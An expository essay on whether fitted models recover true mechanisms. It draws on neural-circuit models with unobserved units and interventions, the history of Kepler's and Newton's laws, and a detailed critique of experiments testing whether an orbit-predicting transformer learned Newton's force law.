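Unrecorded neurons can make a fitted equation describe the wrong mechanism. Suppose a recorded neuron $x$ receives input from an unrecorded neuron $y$:

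$$\dot x = -x + 0.9y, \qquad \dot y = -0.1y$$

If $x$ and $y$ start at the same value, they stay equal and decay together at rate 0.1. The recording of $x$ then fits $\dot x = -0.1x$ exactly, so $x$ appears to sustain its own activity, although $y$ is driving it. A researcher can detect the mistake by raising $x$ by 1 without changing $y$. After two units of time, 0.14 of the increase remains in the true neuron, while the fitted equation predicts 0.82.

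Qian and others reported this kind of failure in a 2024 paper, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. They fitted recurrent networks to the activity of only some of the units in simulated circuits and found that the fitted networks could have attractors that the original circuits lacked.

Missing neurons don't always have this effect. Dinc, Shai and colleagues (2023), in *CORNN*, developed a fast way to fit equations of the form

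$$\tau\dot r_i = -r_i + \tanh\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}r_j + \sum_j W^{in}_{ij}u_j\Big)$$

with one activity $r_i$ for each recorded neuron. On simulated networks, they report that their method reproduced the underlying attractors even when the recordings left out most of the units. They tested it on networks that performed tasks such as storing three binary values, which require attractors. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Qian and others, since a method may detect attractors that exist and still report some that don't.

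Dinc and colleagues also forbid any neuron from exciting itself. A neuron's activity barely changes over a short time step, so a self-connection could predict most of that activity without explaining it. This rule excludes the wrong equation for $x$ above, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem. If $y$ drives two recorded neurons equally, an equation in which they excite each other fits just as well.

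Models with hidden variables can also fail by containing hidden dynamics that correspond to nothing in the circuit. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the readout, the part of a model that converts hidden variables into neural activity. The problem can arise when different hidden states can produce the same activity. To address it, the paper proposes a readout that is approximately injective, meaning that different hidden states produce different activity.

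Versteeg and colleagues test for invented motion in simulations by trying to predict the model's hidden variables from the true ones. Zang and colleagues predict the true variables from the model's, so a model that contains the true gates can score highly even if it also contains many invented variables. A researcher who knows the true state can run both regressions.

### Training on interventions

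Interventions can also supply the data for fitting a model. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, use hidden variables $x_t$ that change according to

$$x_{t+1} = c_t \odot g(x_t) + Bu_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $g$ is a neural network, $u_t$ is the stimulation and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The entries of $c_t$ are 0 for the variables that the stimulation acts on and 1 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Stimulation therefore replaces the influence of the past on a variable instead of adding to it, which the paper calls a hard intervention.

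Without stimulation, the data can't distinguish two hidden variables $a$ and $b$ from mixtures such as $a + b$ and $a - b$. If an intervention sets $a$ alone, both mixtures change but neither becomes independent of its past, so the mixtures violate the rule that stimulation sets individual variables independently of their past. Tolle and colleagues prove that, with enough data, such interventions determine the hidden variables up to their order, scale and zero point. The proof requires that, for every pair of variables, some intervention acts on exactly one of them. It also assumes an injective readout, Gaussian noise and hidden states that can take any value.

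The method was tested on three models of how neurons reach a decision. Activity settles to a single resting point in one model, stays anywhere along a line in another, and moves into one of two wells in the third. These models can produce indistinguishable recordings. After training on simulated recordings with random stimulation, the nonlinear model recovered the vector field of all three. A version with a linear $g$ merged the two wells into one, so interventions couldn't make up for an equation that was unable to represent both wells.

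For the two-well system, the correlation between true and predicted hidden states rose from near chance with no interventions to almost perfect with about 600. When the number of pulses was fixed, varying their strength improved recovery of the hidden states the most, and irregular timing also helped.

The same experiments compared ways of scoring a model when the true hidden states are unknown. Models scored almost perfectly on reconstruction, in which they see the whole recording before reproducing it, even when their hidden states were wrong. Scores on rollouts from the initial state alone closely tracked the accuracy of the hidden states. Tolle and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Versteeg and others to support the view that reconstruction measures the underlying dynamics poorly.

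In recordings from a macaque's prefrontal cortex, the nonlinear model predicted activity better than the linear one, and its advantage in rollouts was largest on trials with electrical stimulation. In recordings from one epilepsy patient, the researchers held out all trials from one stimulation site. Rollouts from the nonlinear model had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured responses at that site, compared with 0.37 for the linear model.

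This was a fairly easy new site because it lay 3.5 millimetres from a site in the training data. There were only ten test trials, and the proof doesn't cover unseen sites. Electrical stimulation may also not override a neuron's other inputs as completely as the model assumes, although the method tolerated some departure from this assumption in simulations. The result shows useful prediction under a new intervention, but it can't confirm that the model found the true equations for the patient's brain, because nobody knows them.

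### Equations extracted from trained networks

A trained network is much easier to intervene on than a brain, because researchers can read every unit, set any unit to any value and repeat a run exactly. Even so, few published studies seem to extract an equation from a trained recurrent network or transformer and then test it on inputs outside the range used for fitting. Zang and colleagues do something similar, but they start with a known equation and check whether a network's hidden variables follow it.

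The recurrent networks of Torre and colleagues would suit such a test. The researchers trained them on random inputs with a variance of 1 and later varied it between 0.1 and 4. The radius of the hidden-state orbits grew linearly with the variance. A linear equation fitted at variance 1 would instead predict a spread around the fixed point that grows with the square root of the variance, so quadrupling the variance would only double the spread. According to the researchers' analysis, the direct effects of the noise average out, and the orbits depend on squared terms that a linear equation lacks. An extracted equation should predict the orbits at variances of 0.1 and 4 without refitting.

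Torre and colleagues also identified a small group of units, which they call kick neurons, that start the transitions between slow regions of the orbit. They confirmed this role by intervening on the units. An extracted equation should also predict the effect of silencing them. If the equation has only two or three variables, the researcher must specify before the test how silencing a unit changes those variables.

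Setting a unit to a value far outside its normal range may expose an equation's errors in parts of the vector field that the network never reaches on its own. An equation that fails there is not the network's full update rule, but it may still describe how the network computes its outputs on ordinary inputs. To check whether an equation fails only far from normal states, researchers can start with small changes to the state and report the error as the changes grow.

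## What Newton's law predicts that Kepler's laws do not

For the planets, there is both a descriptive law and a mechanistic equation, and astronomers have tested both for more than three centuries. Kepler published his three laws between 1609 and 1619, working from Tycho Brahe's naked-eye measurements:

1. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Its distance from the Sun is $r = a(1-e^2)/(1+e\cos\varphi)$, where $a$ is half the ellipse's longest diameter, $e$ is its eccentricity and $\varphi$ is the angle from the point closest to the Sun.
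2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so $r^2\dot\varphi$ stays constant.
3. The period $T$ satisfies $T^2 = Ka^3$, with the same constant $K$ for every planet.

With $T$ in years and $a$ in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun), $K$ equals 1.

Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, gives the force between any two bodies of masses $M$ and $m$:

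$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a universal constant. Dividing by the planet's mass $m$ gives its acceleration towards the Sun, $GM/r^2$.

The third law follows quickly for a circular orbit. A planet at distance $a$ moves at speed $2\pi a/T$, and circular motion at speed $v$ requires an inward acceleration of $v^2/a$, here $4\pi^2a/T^2$. Setting this equal to $GM/a^2$ gives

$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2a^3}{GM}$$

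The same formula holds for ellipses, so Kepler's constant $K$ is $4\pi^2/GM$, where $M$ is the mass of the star. Kepler could not have learned from the periods of the planets he studied that $K$ depends on $M$, because they all orbit the same star.

Astronomers can use Newton's law to calculate Jupiter's mass from the orbit of one of its moons. Callisto orbits Jupiter at 0.01259 AU in 16.69 days, which gives $K = T^2/a^3 \approx 1{,}047$ in years and AU, so Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass. Astronomers can then use this mass to predict effects elsewhere in the Solar System.

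### Cases that separate the laws

The table compares Kepler's laws, with the constant fitted to the Sun's planets, and Newton's law in five cases.

| Held-out case | Kepler's laws | Newton's law |
|---|---|---|
| Planet 1 AU from a star of two solar masses | Period of 1 year | Period of 0.707 years |
| Jupiter's own orbit | Period of 4,335 days | Period of 4,333 days |
| Saturn, when Jupiter is closest | No effect | Extra pull of about 0.5% of the Sun's |
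| Spacecraft approaching Jupiter at 10 km/s and passing 700,000 km from its centre | No deflection | Turns by about 80 degrees |
| Spacecraft orbiting at 1 AU, with a forward thrust of 0.1 mm/s² for a year | Orbit stays at 1 AU | Orbit grows to about 1.25 AU |

Doubling the star's mass divides a one-year period by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives 0.707 years. Jupiter's period is about 0.05 percent shorter than that of a planet of negligible mass in the same orbit, because Jupiter also pulls the Sun towards itself. The two bodies accelerate towards each other at $G(M+m)/a^2$, so $M+m$ replaces $M$ in the third law.

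The other cases need the full equation of motion for body $i$:

$$\ddot{\mathbf r}_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{Gm_j(\mathbf r_j-\mathbf r_i)}{|\mathbf r_j-\mathbf r_i|^3} + \frac{\mathbf u_i}{m_i}$$

The sum adds the pulls of all the other bodies, and $\mathbf u_i$ is the force from an engine. Small pulls can accumulate. Jupiter completes almost exactly five orbits for every two of Saturn's, so their pulls on each other repeat in nearly the same pattern. Pierre-Simon Laplace showed in 1785 that these repeated pulls move Saturn up to about 0.8 degrees ahead of or behind where its average motion would put it, in a cycle of about 900 years.

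The flyby is a stronger version of the same effect. Seen from Jupiter, the spacecraft follows a hyperbola and turns by an angle $\delta$ given by

$$\sin\frac{\delta}{2} = \frac{1}{1 + qv^2/GM_J}$$

where $q$ is its closest distance, $v$ its approach speed and $M_J$ Jupiter's mass. It leaves Jupiter as fast as it arrived, but its velocity relative to the Sun has changed by almost 13 km/s.

Refitting $K$ for the heavier star would give 0.5, and the third law would then hold for all the light planets of that star. But no value of $K$ can account for a spacecraft turning at Jupiter or spiralling outwards under thrust. Newton's equation also requires Jupiter's position and the engine's force as inputs, but it has terms for them.

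### How far an orbit determines the force

Newton also worked in the opposite direction, from the orbit to the force. He proved that if a body sweeps out equal areas around a fixed point, the force on it points towards or away from that point. The shape of the orbit then determines how the force varies along it. In modern notation, with $u = 1/r$ and $h = r^2\dot\varphi$, the acceleration along the line to the centre is

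$$\ddot r - r\dot\varphi^2 = -h^2u^2\left(\frac{d^2u}{d\varphi^2} + u\right)$$

For Kepler's ellipse, $u = 1/r = (1+e\cos\varphi)/[a(1-e^2)]$. Differentiating twice turns $\cos\varphi$ into $-\cos\varphi$, so the cosine cancels in $d^2u/d\varphi^2 + u$ and leaves the constant $1/[a(1-e^2)]$. The acceleration is proportional to $u^2(d^2u/d\varphi^2 + u)$, and therefore to $u^2$, which is the inverse-square law. This is Proposition 11 of the first book of Newton's *Principia*.

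Proposition 10 covers an elliptical orbit with the centre of force at the centre of the ellipse. The motion $x = A\cos\omega t$, $y = B\sin\omega t$ follows this ellipse and sweeps out equal areas in equal times about its centre. Its acceleration is $-\omega^2$ times the position, so the force is proportional to the distance from the centre, as it is for a spring.

Two very different forces can thus produce the same ellipse, and the timing of the motion shows which one is acting. The Earth moves about 3.4 percent faster at its closest point to the Sun than at its farthest. Under the spring-like force, it would move equally fast at both ends of the ellipse.

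A single orbit shows the force only at the distances it covers, which for the Earth are 0.983 to 1.017 AU from the Sun. The third law extends the result to other distances, because the acceleration $4\pi^2a/T^2$ is proportional to $1/a^2$ when $T^2$ is proportional to $a^3$. Newton extended it further by comparing the Moon with falling objects. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so its acceleration should be 1/3,600 of the 9.8 m/s² at the Earth's surface, or 0.0027 m/s². The Moon's distance and period give the same value.

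In 1873, Joseph Bertrand asked which central forces that depend only on distance make all bounded orbits close on themselves. *An English translation of Bertrand's theorem* (Santos, Soares and Tort, 2007) explains that only the inverse-square force and the spring-like force do.

In 1877 Bertrand asked more broadly which forces make every orbit a conic section (an ellipse, parabola or hyperbola) if the force may depend on position in any way. According to *Projective dynamics and classical gravitation* (Albouy, 2005), Bertrand argued that the force had to be central, and Gaston Darboux and Georges-Henri Halphen independently found two classes of solutions. One contains Newton's attraction and every version of it obtained by stretching or shearing space. The other contains the spring-like force and the versions of it obtained by projective transformations, which distort space as a perspective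 drawing does.

For example, stretching the $y$-axis by a factor of 2 turns Newton's attraction into

$$\ddot{\mathbf r} = -\frac{GM\,\mathbf r}{(x^2+y^2/4)^{3/2}}$$

All bounded orbits that miss the centre are still ellipses, but the strength of the force now depends on direction. A circular orbit becomes an ellipse with the centre of force in the middle, and on that one orbit the force matches a spring's exactly. Elliptical orbits therefore don't establish Newton's law unless one also knows that the Sun is at a focus or assumes that the force depends only on distance. Albouy doubts that anyone has completely solved the 1877 problem, because Bertrand's argument shows only that the lines of force are straight. If the force exists only outside some curve, those lines could be tangents to the curve instead of meeting at one point.

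### A rival to the ellipse

Real measurements have errors, so curves other than ellipses can fit them. Around 1675, Giovanni Domenico Cassini proposed an oval on which the product of the distances to the two foci is constant, rather than their sum, as on an ellipse. In 1740, his son Jacques used it to calculate the Sun's apparent motion, assuming that the motion looks uniform from the empty focus. In *Why Cassini's Oval Could Not Replace Kepler's Ellipse?*, Descamps (2026) finds that this model never differs from Kepler's by more than 14.9 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Jacques Cassini considered a difference of 14 arcseconds barely perceptible.

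The difference grows roughly with the square of the eccentricity. For Mars, whose orbit is about 5.5 times as eccentric as Earth's, it would reach about 7.5 arcminutes, close to the 8-arcminute error that had led Kepler to reject one of his own models of Mars. Mars was therefore a much better test case than the Sun.

Even for Mars, a good fit could mislead. Descamps reports that Ismaël Boulliau's geometric model, as Boulliau corrected it in 1657, fits 28 of Brahe's observations of the planet better than Kepler's theory does.

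Descamps also derives the force that would keep a planet on Cassini's oval if the area law held around the Sun. Under Newton's law, the acceleration multiplied by $r^2$ is the same for every planet at every point. On the oval, this product would vary by about 0.02 percent either side of its middle value for the Earth's eccentricity, and by about 3 percent for Mercury's. Cassini's oval can therefore describe one nearly circular orbit very well, but planets with different eccentricities would need different force formulas.

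### What an orbit reveals about mass

A planet's mass appears on both sides of $m\ddot{\mathbf r} = -GMm\,\mathbf r/r^3$ and cancels, so a planet of one Earth mass and a planet of ten, released from the same place at the same velocity, follow almost the same path around the Sun. The force on the heavier planet is ten times stronger, but the path determines only the acceleration. A transformer trained only on the paths of light planets can therefore learn the acceleration from them but not the force.

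The planet's mass does not cancel exactly, because the planet also moves its star. This motion shortens the Earth's year by only about 47 seconds. The orbit depends on $G(M+m)$, so one orbit can't separate the two masses. Astronomers measure a planet's mass through its effect on another body, such as a moon, another planet or the star. These orbits give only $G$ times the mass. Converting this to kilograms requires a laboratory measurement of $G$, which Henry Cavendish's experiment of 1798 made possible.

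### Halley's comet, Neptune and Mercury

In 1705, Edmond Halley argued that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object and would return around 1758. The two intervals between these appearances differed by more than a year, which a fixed Keplerian ellipse doesn't allow. Repeating the last interval would have put the comet's closest approach to the Sun in August 1757. Alexis Clairaut, with Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, used Newton's law to calculate how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet, and predicted a closest approach in mid-April 1759. It occurred on 13 March 1759, about a month before Clairaut's date and 19 months after the date given by repeating the interval.

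By the 1840s, Uranus was more than an arcminute from the position predicted by Newton's law, even after astronomers had allowed for Jupiter and Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams separately assumed that the law was right and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain the difference. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's position.

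Le Verrier had put Neptune's average distance from the Sun at about 36 AU, but it is 30, and his estimate of its mass was about twice the true value. A heavier planet farther away has much the same effect on Uranus, so the data gave Neptune's direction much more accurately than its distance or mass.

Le Verrier then tried the same approach on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves around the Sun by about 575 arcseconds a century. The pulls of the other planets explain about 532 of these, which leaves 43. In 1859 Le Verrier, whose own figure for the remainder was 38, suggested that it was caused by unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched there for a planet they named Vulcan. Some reported seeing it, but nobody confirmed a sighting.

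A prediction from Newton's law depends on the law and on a list of bodies with their masses, positions and velocities. When it fails, any of these may be wrong. The predictions for Uranus failed because the list was missing a planet, much as the correct equations for the simulated fish failed when the researchers left out its visual input. The predictions for Mercury failed because the law was wrong. An extra planet could have explained the errors in either orbit, so astronomers had to look for the planets to find out whether the list or the law was at fault.

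A modified law also has to be tested on an orbit that wasn't used to fit it. In 1894, Asaph Hall pointed out that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would produce Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds. But the same exponent would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, which Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion soon ruled out.

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, adds a turn per orbit of

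$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For Mercury, this is about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 a century over 415 orbits. None of its constants had been adjusted to fit Mercury. Newton's law had passed its earlier tests because its error is so small, and it remains accurate enough for every case in the table of Kepler's and Newton's predictions.

### Kepler's third law around other stars

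A descriptive law can also extrapolate well. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, tested this with planets of other stars, using a copy of data from the NASA Exoplanet Archive. They fitted models to 1,881 planets orbiting closer than 0.5 AU and tested them on 481 planets between 0.5 and 20 AU. Their simplest model was a straight line in logarithms:

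$$\log T = c + b_a\log a + b_M\log M$$

The third law, with the star's mass included, implies $b_a = 1.5$ and $b_M = -0.5$. The fit gave 1.493 and $-0.493$. Even at 20 AU, 40 times the edge of the training range, the error in $b_a$ changes the predicted period by less than 3 percent. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average period, so planets with long periods affect it most.

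| Model | Inputs | Error below 0.5 AU | Error from 0.5 to 20 AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $\log a$, $\log M$ | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| SINDy | $\log a$, $\log M$ | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Straight line | $\log a$ | 16.4% | 21.2% |
| Neural network | $\log a$, $\log M$ | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Neural network | $a$, $M$ | 6.9% | 79.0% |

Leaving out the star's mass raised the straight line's held-out error more than fivefold. Replacing the mass with the star's radius gave an error of 16.3 percent, so this related quantity was only a partial substitute. Besides the right variables, the model needed a form that continues correctly outside the training range. The neural network with the same logarithms fitted the close planets about as well as the straight line did but failed on the distant ones.

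The fitted line has no force term, so it couldn't predict a flyby or the effect of an engine. It succeeded because Newton's law gives the same relation between period, distance and mass for all these planets, apart from small corrections. A test that changes only distance and stellar mass therefore can't distinguish the extended third law from Newton's law, however far it extrapolates.

The data may also make the test too easy. Astronomers who detect a planet by the dimming of its star measure its period directly, but they usually calculate its distance from the period and the star's mass using the third law. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *About the Planetary Systems Composite Planet Data Table* also cautions that a row can combine values from different sources and include calculated ones. For any planet whose distance came from the third law, the regression only recovers the formula used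 to calculate that distance. A stricter test would use planets whose distances astronomers measured another way, for instance from images that show the planet beside its star.

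## Testing an orbit-predicting transformer for Newton's force law

The line fitted to the exoplanets predicts their periods well without containing a force, and a neural network that predicts orbits might also work without one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planets. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law and concluded that it had not. Their experiments show that the network computes forces badly after further training, but give weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits.

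### The orbits and the network

Each training sequence describes a simulated solar system with one to ten planets. The star's mass is between 0.5 and 5 solar masses. The planets orbit at 0.3 to 42 AU, and their masses range from less than Mercury's to about Jupiter's ($10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ solar masses, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale).

Each sequence lists 1,000 positions, spaced one week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the rest. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis, from $-50$ to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide. Each position takes two tokens, one for $x$ and one for $y$, so the 10 million training sequences contain 20 billion tokens. They trained the transformer, which has 109 million weights, to predict the next token.

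The transformer's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data. The mean squared error was $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ one step ahead and $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ after a rollout of 100 steps. The baseline errors suggest that these errors use 50 AU as the unit of length. If so, the typical error was about 0.007 AU (half a bin) after one step and 0.3 AU after 100 steps, compared with about 10 AU for a persistence forecast after 100 steps.

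These are in-distribution results, because the new systems came from the same ranges as the training systems. The simulation also leaves out the planets' pull on one another, which is small. It finds each planet's place on its ellipse by solving Kepler's equation,

$$\frac{2\pi t}{T} = E - e\sin E$$

where $t$ is the time since the planet's closest approach to the star, $T$ its period, $e$ the eccentricity and $E$ an angle that fixes the position. Kepler's laws, with the star's mass included in the third, therefore reproduce every sequence exactly. So does Newton's law with the same simplification. The two are rival equations on these data, and no score for orbit prediction could show which of them the network resembles.

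### Respecting and distinguishing states

Vafa and colleagues looked for the difference in how the network learns new tasks. Many functions fit any small set of examples, so a learning method has to favour some over others, a preference called its inductive bias. If a network has learned that only a planet's current state matters, it should favour functions of that state when it learns something new from a few examples. The inductive bias probe tests this by fine-tuning the network, which means training it a little further on new data.

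As a simple example with a finite number of states, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and each move is "right", "left" or "stay". The sequences "right, stay" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. A synthetic task assigns a random label, 0 or 1, to each position. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the network on some labelled sequences, records its answers for others, and repeats this with new random labels.

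Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that a sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the answer of the network after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. One score measures whether the network respects states, by giving the same answer to sequences that end in the same state:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big[\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \;\big|\; \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big]$$

The other measures whether it distinguishes states that differ:

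$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big[\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \;\big|\; \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big]$$

For the three sequences above, the average scores depend on what the network's answers are based on:

| Basis of the answers | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| The position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the last move | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (one answer for all sequences) | 1 | 0 |

The second network treats "right, stay" and "stay, right" as different, although both end in the same position, and treats "stay, right" and "right, right" as the same, although they end in different positions. Even the correct network has a D-IB of 0.5, because two positions receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On a line with five positions, their transformer always predicted a legal next move, but it scored 0.48 for treating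 sequences that end in the same position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that end in different positions.

They found a similar gap in Othello, a board game in which the state is the arrangement of pieces. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9 percent of the time, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.62. It was worse at distinguishing two boards that allow the same next moves (0.46) than two that allow different ones (0.63). When they fine-tuned a related network to output the whole board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. The networks seem to track only the part of the state needed to predict the next move.

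The Othello experiments also cast doubt on the scores. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores transfer better to new tasks about the board, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they omit the signs of these correlations. They combine the two scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB). For a task about pieces on the edge of the board, their published figures give a correlation of $-0.96$ between this ratio and accuracy, so networks with better scores did worse. Excluding one untrained network weakens the correlation to about $-0.43$. Training the transformer on Othello games lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62 but raised its accuracy on another board task from 75 to 96 percent. A poor score on the probe therefore does not show that a network has learned nothing useful about the state.

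### The probe applied to orbits

The state of a planet is continuous, so two sequences almost never end in exactly the same state. The probe instead checks whether sequences with similar states receive similar answers. Its basic quantity is the extrapolative predictability of two inputs, which measures how well the answer for one predicts the answer for the other across many tasks:

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\, \mathbb E_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x_i)),\, \hat m_D(x_j)\big)\big]$$

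Here $\ell$ is a measure of error and $\mathcal H$ a set of functions that may convert one answer into the other. For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues allow no conversion and use squared error, so the formula becomes

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\mathbb E_D\big[\big(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\big]$$

It is zero if the network always gives both inputs the same answer, and more negative the more the answers differ.

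To know how much they should differ, the researchers fit an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state:

$$m^*_D = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(g(\phi(x)),\, y\big)$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the set of functions that the tasks may use. Replacing $\hat m_D$ with $m^*_D$ in the formula for $\hat I$ gives the oracle's predictability, $I^*$. The final score is the network's average over all pairs of inputs for which the oracle's value lies in a given interval:

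$$\text{IB}(s_1, s_2) = \mathbb E\big[\hat I(x_i, x_j) \;\big|\; s_1 \le I^*(x_i, x_j) \le s_2\big]$$

The experiment had six steps:

1. Describe each point of an orbit by six numbers: the two masses, the planet's position relative to the star (two coordinates) and its relative velocity (two more).
2. Define a task as a weighted sum of these numbers. Draw 50 random sets of weights and keep the one that best preserves the distances between states.
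3. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on 100 examples of the task.
4. Repeat this for 100 tasks and record every copy's answers on the same held-out inputs.
5. Fit the oracle, either a linear function or a very small neural network, to the same tasks.
6. Sort pairs of inputs into 20 groups by how far apart the oracle's answers are, and compute the average distance between the transformer's answers in each group.

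If the transformer extrapolated like the oracle, a plot of one distance against the other would follow the diagonal, but the actual plot was far from it. The fine-tuned copies often produced similar outputs for very different states, and their outputs often differed when the states were nearly identical.

This result does little to show whether the network learned Newton's laws or Kepler's. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. A network that had learned Kepler's laws perfectly would therefore also have the Newtonian state of position and velocity. It could still do badly on the probe, because the tasks are simple functions of Newton's coordinates and may be complicated functions of Kepler's. For instance, a planet just before its closest approach and one just after it are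 close together in space, but their angles along the orbit are 359 and 1 degrees.

The scale of the six numbers also matters, but the appendix does not specify it. If positions are in AU and masses in solar masses, positions are typically in the tens and a planet's mass is at most 0.001. The tasks then depend mostly on position, and the probe mainly measures whether the network can learn to output a weighted sum of coordinates from 100 examples. If the researchers rescaled all six numbers to the same spread, the planet's mass accounts for about a sixth of a typical random task, although the network may not be able to infer that mass from a sequence of positions. The oracle receives the mass either way, and the linear oracle also has the task's linear form built in.

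A better reference would be an identical transformer trained to output the true state and then fine-tuned on the same 100 examples. If its results also deviated from the diagonal, the fine-tuning would be at fault.

### Predicting the force vector

The force tests are more specific to Newton's law. In one, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on each of the Sun's eight planets, using the true force at a random 1 percent of the points, or roughly ten per planet. They then compared its predictions with the true force at the remaining points. The predicted forces had the wrong magnitudes and often pointed away from the Sun.

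The planets' masses cannot explain this failure. The researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which cancels both masses and the gravitational constant:

$$\frac{F(t)}{F_{\max}} = \frac{r_{\min}^2}{r(t)^2}$$

For the Earth, this ratio stays between 0.93 and 1, so the correct output is a vector of almost constant length that points at the Sun. A spring-like force would give exactly the same vectors on a circular orbit, so success would not have been strong evidence for an inverse-square law. The fine-tuned network failed at a more basic task, turning a planet's position into the direction of the Sun.

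The cause may be how the network represents positions. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the learned vectors for the 7,000 bins reproduce the coordinates only roughly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. About 80 labelled points is also very little data for adjusting 109 million weights.

The oracle did well on this task, but it doesn't need a force law to do so. It averages the forces at the two labelled points whose true states are closest to the new one. On a circular orbit with ten evenly spaced labels, the averaged force points within about 18 degrees of the correct direction. This shows that the labels are informative to a method that receives the true state, which is a weaker result than recovering the force law.

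### Five formulas from one network

For the other force test, the researchers used 10,000 single-planet systems and only the magnitude of the force. They fine-tuned the transformer on 9,000 of the systems, plus two labelled points from each of the remaining 1,000. Of the unlabelled points in those 1,000 systems, they kept the 5,000 with states most similar to those in the fine-tuning data, so they did not intend this as a distant extrapolation. They then used PySR to find a formula for the transformer's predictions in terms of the planet's mass $m_1$, the star's mass $m_2$ and the distance $r$.

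They repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies. With the oracle's predictions, PySR found $m_1m_2/r^2$ every time. With the transformer's, it found a different formula for each sample:

| Sample | Formula for the force | Behaviour, with masses in solar masses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\frac{r}{1+m_2r}\left(1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)$ | Oscillates without limit near some distances |
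| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | Constant to within four parts in a million |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | Changes erratically with the planet's mass |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ | Changes erratically with the planet's mass |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | Oscillates with the star's mass and ignores distance |

In the fourth formula, changing the planet's mass from 1.0000 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵ solar masses takes the sine through more than one and a half cycles. A network is unlikely to compute this from a list of positions. The second formula is a constant. These formulas look like they came from a search that found no pattern and used the remaining terms to fit noise.

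Vafa and colleagues interpret the table as a sign that the transformer constructs a different law for each sample. But according to their appendix, all five samples are random draws from the same test points, with predictions from the same fine-tuned network, which is one fixed function. If PySR finds different formulas for different draws, the formulas are unstable descriptions of that function. The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law closely, but poor evidence that they follow five different laws.

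Both the fine-tuning and the search penalised absolute errors, which may have made matters worse. For circular orbits in the training range, the largest force is about two billion times the smallest. Around the same star, a 1 percent error in the force on a Jupiter-mass planet at 1 AU is 441 times the whole force on a planet with a hundredth of that mass at 21 AU. A network can therefore have a low average error while its predictions for most planets are meaningless. Fitting the logarithm of the force would avoid this.

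PySR's success with the oracle shows that it can find the law in accurate predictions, but not how much error it can tolerate. In the ERBench comparison, PySR recovered only 29 percent of the formulas that generated its data. A simple control would be to add errors as large as the transformer's to the true forces and check whether PySR still returns $m_1m_2/r^2$. If it returned nested cosines instead, the five formulas would show only that the transformer's predictions were inaccurate.

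### Whether the orbit reveals the planet's mass

A planet's path hardly depends on its mass, so in a one-planet system the mass can be inferred only from the star's motion. Liu and colleagues describe the star in these simulations as fixed at the origin. If so, the sequence contains no information about the planet's mass. If the star instead circled the common centre of mass, it would move by more than the width of a bin for only about 4 percent of planets drawn from the stated ranges.

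Even a network that had learned Newton's law exactly would then have to estimate $m_1$. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average mass, about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ solar masses, which would overstate the force more than twofold for 68 percent of the planets. The oracle's input includes the mass, so its success shows that one can find the force from the full state, but the transformer receives only positions.

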